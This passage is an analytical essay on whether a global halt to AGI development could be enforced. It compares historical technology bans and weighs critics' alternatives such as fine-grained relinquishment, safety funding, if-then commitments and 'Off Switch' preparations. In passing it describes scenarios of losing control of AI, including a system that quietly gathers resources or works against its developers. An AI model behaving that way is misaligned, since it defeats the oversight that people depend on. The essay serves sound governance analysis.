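The last premise of the argument against a halt is that no comparable ban has lasted. The academic survey that judged relinquishment not viable relied on this premise. It found no case in which anyone had permanently given up a general-purpose technology like AGI. But governments and scientists have tried to ban many other technologies, and the results differ enough to suggest what makes a ban last.

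### When bans tend to work

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews attempts at restraint that range from margarine, which Canada prohibited from 1886 to 1949, to nuclear weapons. He concludes that a ban can work under these conditions:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious;
- few people want it;
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

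Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. Sandberg also finds that bans restrain research and business more than the technology itself, because most researchers and companies work openly and try to obey the law. Decades of drug prohibition, for example, drastically reduced scientific research into recreational drugs but left the drugs widespread.

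He adds that "none of the bans have been watertight".

### Weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Most members gave up little by joining. The United States had already ended its own weapons programme in 1969, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need for a disease that might spread to its own troops. The Soviet Union, which did want biological weapons, signed the convention and then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian ones.

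The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. South Africa also worked on biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, according to the website Think Global Health.

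The Soviet case casts doubt on how reliably whistleblowers would expose a secret programme. If the programme employed an average of 20,000 people over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and only he exposed it, the rate was one exposure per 320,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AGI project with 500 staff would have less than a 1% chance of exposure within five years, compared with 92% in the earlier example. The Soviet Union was unusually closed, so its rate is probably near the bottom of the range, but closed states are also the violators that inspectors would worry about most.

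Joy took the abandonment of biological weapons as his model for relinquishment. Hughes replied that nobody had given up peaceful biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention protects peaceful work, and genetic engineering grew into a large industry while the treaty was in force. The ban therefore fits the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil accepted. An equivalent treaty for AI would forbid certain weapons but would not restrict AGI research.

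Nuclear weapons require rare materials and distinctive facilities, so they largely meet the condition on visible infrastructure. Countries also want them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have them today. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. Sandberg thinks political pressure slowed it more than legal restrictions did.

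The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for a halt than it appears, because it let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Those countries had a strong reason to stop others from catching up. A halt to AGI, by contrast, would have to bind the United States and China, the two countries best placed to build it.

Governments banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in battle, which the International Committee of the Red Cross said had not happened with a weapon since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. They adopted the ban in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. Armies could hide such lasers in a warehouse, but they could hardly use them in secret, because doctors would see the injuries. Military interest has stayed low. The ban has held so far, but armed forces have instead developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment,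 and Sandberg thinks these may partly circumvent it.

### Laboratories, clinics and software

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous microbes by accident. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules and defer the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the fears faded. By 1982 a company was selling insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

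The scientists who paused this work were the people who most wanted to do it. Nobody inspected their laboratories, but the field was small, and a secret result was worth little to a researcher who needed to publish. As far as anyone knows, the moratorium held for all seven months. It delayed the technology slightly and made the early work more careful.

This case is a useful test of Sandberg's conditions because he did not draw them from it. The pause should have failed by those conditions, since the equipment was modest, demand was strong and many laboratories could do the work. A pause that people expect to end seems to need less favourable conditions than a permanent ban.

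Human reproductive cloning became a serious prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Most countries banned it. A private clinic could attempt it without large facilities, and overseers would probably find out only if someone talked or tested the child's genes. Even so, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand, so the case shows little about whether a ban can stop people who want to break it.

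The US struggled to enforce export controls on encryption, a technology that was in strong demand and consisted only of code. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition because it feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it, but banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters also published the program's code as a printed book, which they could legally export for others to scan. Officials knew that copies were abroad but could not retrieve them, and in 2000 they dropped most of the controls.

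The export controls on encryption had some effect. American companies sold weakened versions of their products abroad for years, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys those versions used. Encryption is a good guide to what would happen if a finished AI model leaked, but a poorer guide to controlling training, because writing encryption software such as PGP, unlike training a large AI model, didn't require a data centre.

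### Chinese ships and Japanese guns

In *Enough* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben cited older and more sweeping examples. China gave up long-distance seafaring in the fifteenth century, and Japan gave up firearms in the seventeenth. He argued that if whole civilisations could give up such useful technologies, people today could do the same.

The Chinese example is doubtful. Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of the sea bans, usually dated from 1371 to 1727, "highly debatable". Emperors aimed them at pirates and rebels and changed their purpose and severity over time. The most famous Chinese voyages, which reached East Africa, took place between 1405 and 1433, when private overseas trade was already illegal. The bans therefore restricted who could sail, and the court ended the voyages in a separate decision.

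Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking after unifying the country, and gun use in war declined. But guns never disappeared. Farmers kept them to protect crops from animals, and the government kept its own. Japan was also at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so one authority made the decision and few people had a military use for better guns. These circumstances closely fit Sandberg's conditions.

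Neither China's nor Japan's restraint lasted once stronger foreign powers confronted them. British warships defeated China in the war of 1839 to 1842, and Japan rearmed quickly after an American fleet arrived in 1853. These cases support the warning by Kurzweil and McGinnis about giving up a technology alone, but they provide little evidence about agreements among rivals.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

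In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people overestimate the pressure to build whatever is possible. She lists technologies that she considers valuable but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking and the genetic modification of humans. She also cites the recombinant DNA moratorium and US regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

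The research group she helped to found has tried to estimate what people gave up. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three cases that the group has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
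| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards slowed the research |

These cases refute the claim that someone always builds a technology if it is valuable enough. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about general-purpose technologies, because none of them involves one. The incentives also differ from those for AGI. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, whereas a company that built AGI could keep much of the profit. Countries that rejected nuclear power could get electricity in other ways. A commenter on the forum essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds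 that an AI developer can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much sooner than the builder of a nuclear plant.

Some countries can also give up a technology while others keep using it. Italy abandoned nuclear power after a 1987 referendum, and its decision did not depend on whether France did the same. A permanent ban on AGI, however, would fail if a single country developed it.

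Grace's argument is stronger for an AI that its makers expect to escape their control. She compares it to a machine that nobody would want, and argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build something that would harm them. This is again an assurance game, which depends on developers believing in the danger.

### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to stop the development of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

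In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned against creating it. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. This condition is a strong version of the precautionary principle, and scientists appear to be following it.

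Governments have done less. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require a new law. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. In September, the Chinese site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was needed.

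An earlier American funding ban suggests that this one might have a limited effect. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg recounts that private funders kept paying for embryonic stem cell research, several states added their own money, and the field continued.

Even people who agree that mirror life is dangerous disagree about where to draw the line. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says some scientists regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that would build a mirror cell's proteins, as a red line, while others think it could be useful for making drugs. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a warning about mirror life, argues in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that the line should be well short of the final danger, so that a small breach would do less harm. The same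 article quotes a dissenter, the biochemist David Perrin, who thinks that several common antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria and that drug-resistant germs are a greater threat.

Overseers may also have materials to monitor. Slides from a 2025 presentation to the US National Academies suggest tracking purchases of short pieces of mirror DNA and RNA, much as inspectors might track AI chips. Another proposal would limit how much of a mirror genome suppliers could sell.

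The effort to prevent mirror life has not yet faced a hard test, because nobody can make a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts that possibility 10 to 30 years away. Demand for mirror organisms is also very low. Drug makers want mirror molecules, but chemists can make those without mirror bacteria, and the WHO sees few other foreseeable benefits. The useful part of AI is much harder to separate from the dangerous part, because the ability to do any intellectual work makes AGI both valuable and frightening.

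### How AGI scores

The table rates each modern case against Sandberg's conditions and adds AGI for comparison.

| Technology | Facilities | Demand | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Easy to disguise as civilian | Low in most states, high in a few | Each state | Most complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| Nuclear weapons | Large and distinctive | High | Each state, under pressure from great powers | Slowed |
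| Blinding lasers | Small, but use is obvious | Low | Each state | Stopped so far, with substitutes |
| Recombinant DNA | Ordinary laboratories | High | A small profession and its funders | Paused for months |
| Human cloning | Clinics | Very low | Each state | Stopped so far |
| Strong encryption | Almost none | High | One government, against a world market | Failed |
| Mirror life | Advanced laboratories | Very low | Scientists and funders, so far | Known work stopped |
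| AGI | Large for training, small for copying | Very high | Two rival powers and a few companies | |

Training the most capable AI models takes large sites and scarce equipment, as enriching uranium does, which would make a ban easier to enforce. But the sites needed for a given result keep shrinking, and a finished model would be almost as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP.

Demand is a greater obstacle to a ban on AGI than to a ban in any other case in the table, for the economic, military and medical reasons that Koonin gives. Demand could fall if leaders came to believe that AGI would escape their control, but most of the bans that held did not depend on such a change of mind.

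No single government could decide on a halt either, since Washington and Beijing would both have to agree. Control of the chip supply chain could partly make up for this. In 2006 the United States restricted online gambling by forbidding banks and card companies to process payments to gambling sites. Some gamblers got round the rule, but Sandberg credits it with preventing an online market aimed at Americans from growing. Chip makers could play a similar role to the banks in a halt. AGI also still depends on research by companies that mostly obey the law, and Sandberg finds that bans work best on such organisations. This would not apply to a government's own secret project.

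Nuclear weapons are therefore the closest precedent for restricting training, and encryption is the closest for restricting finished models. Together they suggest that a determined international effort could delay AGI, at least while training it takes a great deal of hardware, but would be unlikely to prevent it permanently.

### What so few cases can prove

That estimate is uncertain because the cases are few and were not chosen at random. Sandberg drew his conditions from most of the examples in the table, so we should expect them to fit. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for instances of restraint, so it cannot show how often restraint fails. Sceptics who cite drugs and encryption select cases where restraint failed. Some evidence is also missing, because a technology that nobody built may leave no record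 and a successful secret programme may never be discovered.

There is no precedent for giving up a general-purpose technology, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds that a ban would fail. Even if each serious attempt by governments had a 63% chance of success, three attempts would all fail about one time in 20. Nobody has seriously tried to impose a worldwide ban on electricity or computers even once. The lack of attempts does suggest that few people want to give up a technology once it is useful for almost everything.

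A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Italy's rejection of nuclear power shows that a country can turn down a valuable technology, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large state can break a treaty for years without other governments learning the full extent. Neither case is enough to estimate how likely a halt to AGI is to hold.

Sandberg expects that someone will sooner or later develop any deadly technology that is easy to make, whatever the law says. But the delay can be long. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine in the nineteenth century that engineers could probably have built with the tools of the day, but most of it was not completed until 1991 because few people would pay for it. A halt to AGI would have to delay development even though companies and governments were eager to pay for it.

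## What do critics of a blanket halt propose instead, and does it avoid the same problems?

Most critics of a halt prefer policies that don't depend on stopping more advanced AI, because so many people want it. Such a policy is easier to enforce than a halt only if it depends less on precise definitions, rivals' cooperation and inspection.

### Giving up only the dangerous parts

Kurzweil endorsed fine-grained relinquishment. His examples included a guideline against machines that replicate in the wild and a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had proposed a safer design, the Broadcast Architecture, in which each machine has to get those instructions from a secure central server.

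AI companies have a similar arrangement when customers can use a model only through the company's servers. This is how Anthropic could withdraw two models within a day in June 2026. A model that anyone can download is more like a replicator with its own code. A fine-grained rule could forbid companies from releasing the weights of their most capable models but let them sell access. Officials could easily spot a public release, but the rule would not stop a company from building AGI and keeping it on its own servers.

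A rule against the dangerous abilities would be harder to write. Kurzweil quoted the terrorist Ted Kaczynski on how the good and bad parts of modern technology depend on one another, and agreed that they are deeply entangled. He was arguing against giving up whole fields, but the entanglement also makes it difficult to remove only the dangerous part of a field.

A narrow ban is also harder to verify than a halt that leaves data centres switched off. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is particularly difficult even under the treaty he proposes. Kurzweil also wanted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, so his alternative would intrude on privacy in some of the same ways as a halt.

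### Paying for safer AI

McGinnis wanted the US government to fund friendly AI instead of prohibiting the dangerous kinds. He admitted that the government didn't know enough to write requirements for such a project, or even to define the finished product clearly, which would make it hard to offer a prize. He proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists, like those that review medical research for the National Institutes of Health, fund projects designed both to advance AI and to include safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results.

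Public grants for friendly AI don't require any foreign government's agreement, and a panel can judge a proposal without a legal definition of AGI. McGinnis hoped that friendly AI would keep a head start in computing power and help people guard against other kinds of AI. But private companies now train the most advanced models, so a modest public programme would not have that lead, and its safeguards would matter only if those companies adopted them. Grants that advance AI could also bring AGI closer.

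Differential technology development is more selective about what it speeds up. Sandberg describes it as changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they reduce. Some protective technologies modify the dangerous one, such as code locks on nuclear weapons. Others defend against it from outside, as new encryption methods will against quantum computers that could break today's codes. Still others are safer substitutes, such as the chemicals that replaced those damaging the ozone layer. For AI, the most obvious candidates are methods for making systems pursue the goals people intend. Sandberg also counts tools for verifying compliance as protective, so the same policy could fund the inspection methods that a halt needs.

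A protective technology can be developed even if only one funder is willing to pay for it. If each of ten funders has a 20% chance of recognising that the technology is worth developing, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Voluntary restraint, by contrast, can fail because of one developer's mistake. If each of ten developers has a 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is an 89% chance that at least one builds it. In a paper with four colleagues, Sandberg suggests that governments, philanthropists and companies could all use the approach, and that it may be particularly promising for AI.

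The funders still have to predict which technologies will protect people. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. Sandberg expects such predictions to be less reliable for general-purpose technologies such as AI. For example, a method that makes AI follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more profitable and more useful to criminals.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a strategic survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defences can keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. People may also fail to use the defences they have. Sandberg recounts that the US military took many years to fully implement the locks on nuclear weapons, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

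Safety research can still help when only some developers use it. In the earlier example, a careful developer (4% chance of catastrophe) was five times as likely to build AGI first as a careless one (10%), so the overall risk was 5%. If new research cut each developer's risk by a quarter, the overall risk would fall to 3.75%. If only the careful developer used the research, it would fall to about 4.2%, which is two-thirds of the full benefit. If only the careful developer joined a halt, the overall risk would rise to 10%.

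### Watching companies and strengthening defences

Koonin assumes that several countries will go on developing advanced AI and wants to influence how they do it. Developers in the United States would keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body could read these in confidence and require a company to fix problems before they became crises.

He takes this idea from bank supervision but explains why the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't easily escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked supervision could move abroad or release its models openly. A company's threat to do so is more believable under a halt, however, because an order to stop gives it much more reason to leave than a requirement to keep records.

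Koonin's defensive measures need even less cooperation. Whatever other countries do, a government can protect its critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, build tools to detect hostile systems and help companies guard their model weights. He also wants public money for interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Companies underfund this work because the benefits go to everyone. He expects progress in this research to make later oversight easier.

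Internationally, he would pursue agreements on a few uses of AI that have limited benefits and could do severe harm:

- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- the design of biological or chemical weapons;
- attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Governments would give up little by accepting these limits, as with blinding lasers. But Koonin's verification problem applies here too. If outsiders can't tell training a language model from forecasting the weather, they can't easily tell whether a military laboratory is using AI to design a pathogen. He models such an agreement on DNA order screening, which checks what customers buy rather than what their computers do. He warns that AI is weakening this safeguard by helping people design dangerous sequences that the screening databases may not recognise.

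Koonin's most contentious recommendation is for the United States to stay ahead in AI. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". The policy needs no treaty. But China can adopt the same goal, and only one of them can lead. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a close contest pushes the leader to cut back on safety. Koonin's other measures could reduce that danger, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to move quickly.

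### Innovation without permission

Permissionless innovation means that people may develop and sell new technology without first proving it safe. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) recommends it as the starting point for AI policy. Critics of a product would have to show that it was dangerous, and their analysis would have to count the benefits people would lose if the government restricted it. Lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law would deal with most harms after they occurred.

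Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, argues that engineers learn from failures that no regulator would have predicted. He adds that regulators rarely revise their rules. A 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

Remedies after the fact can work for a faulty hiring program, because its victims can sue and its makers can correct it, but after extinction nobody would be left to sue or learn from the mistake. Thierer accepts strict controls in advance for some harms, including catastrophic and irreversible ones, and puts autonomous weapons in that category. Whether AGI belongs there depends on how much proof he would require. If he required evidence that catastrophe was probable, the available evidence would not be enough.

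In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) rejects bans and pauses as futile. He prefers constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, and "soft law" (informal norms and agreements). He also wants the United States to keep up with its adversaries' capabilities. Because soft law is voluntary, it needs little inspection but cannot stop a determined developer.

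Putting the burden of proof on the regulator is also a problem because the companies hold most of the evidence. A regulator who saw only published material, such as METR's redacted report on Anthropic, might be unable to prove a danger that the company's records would reveal. Permissionless innovation therefore needs strong disclosure rules to make its exception for catastrophic harm workable.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments would have to regulate AI to some extent if it became as important in war as nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy. In their view, support for leaving AI to the market therefore tends to rest on doubt that it will ever become that powerful.

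### Stopping only after a warning

A company or government could instead promise to stop if a stated danger sign appears. Winter and Bullock list such if-then commitments among the ways to keep regulation flexible. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because sceptics expect it never to take effect.

A company that makes an if-then commitment gives up little until the specified sign appears, but it must then give up the most, because the technology is at its most valuable. Like the commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped, such a promise is hard for one company to keep alone, so once the sign appears it needs the same cooperation as a halt.

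Someone also has to decide what counts as a warning sign. Barnett and Scher suggest several possibilities, including a small disaster, an AI system that slowly acquires resources on its own, and an AI system that its developers catch working against them. They note that the same evidence convinces some people and not others. Governments might therefore disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared.

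A numerical trigger is clearer but can go out of date quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, since the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power.

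The warning must also come early enough. Suppose a danger sign appears 12 months before developers lose control of AI and takes about 16 weeks to become public, as METR's doubts about the models Anthropic had in July 2026 did. If a government then needed six months to stop development, it would finish with about two months to spare. If it first had to create an inspection system, which could take years, it would finish much too late.

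### Preparing to stop

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" now: the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments could do this without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. They would find out where the chips are, decide who could order a shutdown and rehearse for an emergency. They could also prepare different levels of response, so that a limited danger would not require a complete halt.

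A halt might at first cover only the United States. Barnett and Scher think this would be unstable because other countries would eventually catch up. But it could allow time for negotiations, and what the United States gave up by halting would show other governments that it took the danger seriously.

They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a coordinated halt, and as high under either light regulation or an American race for superintelligence. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low one applies only once a halt is in place, which they accept would be difficult to achieve.

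Keeping open the option to halt AI development may also require restrictions before anyone decides to use it. If companies release sufficiently capable models for anyone to download, or governments lose track of too many chips, governments may no longer be able to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could prevent such releases. Their proposal is less disruptive than an immediate halt, but it would still limit what some developers could do now.

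Winter and Bullock try to avoid even that. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to leave AI companies largely unrestricted for now while the government spends heavily on its ability to respond later. The strategy includes confidential reports to officials, outside audits, whistleblower protection, better security against theft and hiring more experts. They say one reporting rule, which the government abandoned after President Trump took office, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

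They argue that if AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless can still be worth paying for. They oppose a treaty banning the development of the most advanced AI and think it has no realistic chance of being adopted soon, but they urge its supporters to back these measures as well.

The two proposals differ on emergency powers. Winter and Bullock leave out any radical expansion of them, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. This reduces the danger of abuse, but officials might see a catastrophe coming and lack the legal power to stop it. Barnett and Scher would give some legitimate authority that power and rely on shared international control to prevent misuse. Winter and Bullock's measures are also mostly domestic, so the US government would learn much more from them about American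 companies than about Chinese ones.

### Would other safety rules fail too?

Advocates of a halt can reply that cheating would also undermine the critics' alternatives. A secret project that ignored a halt would also ignore a licence, a mandatory safety test or a promise to stop at a danger sign. Koonin writes that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not", which applies to every burdensome safety rule. If a test delayed a model by a year, its developer could lose a year's lead. If secret defection is a sufficient reason to reject a halt, it is also a reason to reject that test.

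Advocates can also argue that a halt might still delay AGI even if some developers evade it. The length of the delay depends on how much secrecy slows those developers. Suppose AGI is three years away and, after a halt, work continues only in secret. At a quarter of the former pace, AGI takes 12 years, a delay of nine. At 90% of the former pace, the delay is only four months.

The critics' best answer is that a measure is less vulnerable to cheating if complying with it means giving up little. Under the earlier compliance condition, a penalty of 400 and a 10% chance of detection deter any violation worth less than 40 to the violator. That is enough to enforce a reporting rule that is worth 5 to break, but not a halt if breaking it is worth 100. Defences have a further advantage, because a well-protected power grid stays protected when another country cheats.

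| Option | What must people define? | Who must cooperate? | What must they inspect? | What is lost if one party cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket halt | AGI, or a measurable limit short of it | Every country able to build AGI | Chips, data centres and perhaps research | Possibly everything, if the cheat builds AGI |
| Fine-grained relinquishment | Each forbidden design or use | Everyone able to build it | Products, and sometimes laboratories | Protection against that particular danger |
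| Public funding and differential technology development | Which projects reduce risk | One funder, then the developers who use the results | Nothing | The benefit from developers who don't use the results |
| Koonin's domestic transparency and defences | Which companies must keep records | Companies within the country | Company records | Warning about that company, though the defences remain |
| Permissionless innovation | Which harms justify intervention | Nobody in advance | Little before harm occurs | Little, because it forbids little |
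| If-then commitment | The danger sign | Everyone close to reaching it | The abilities of unreleased models | As much as under a halt, once the sign appears |
| Preparing to stop | What the authorities must be able to shut down | Domestic companies first, then other powers | Company records, then chips | Some readiness, or the whole option if a dangerous model spreads |

The alternatives least weakened by cheating also do the least to prevent AGI. A company could file every report, pass every audit and still build it. Safety research and stronger defences might make AGI less dangerous, but people who think it can't be made safe in time won't accept them as a substitute for a halt.

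Modest measures can also make a demanding rule easier to enforce. Audits, whistleblower protection and chip records raise the chance of detecting violations, and a 25% chance would be enough to enforce the halt in this example. These measures would help more against companies than against a government's own secret project.
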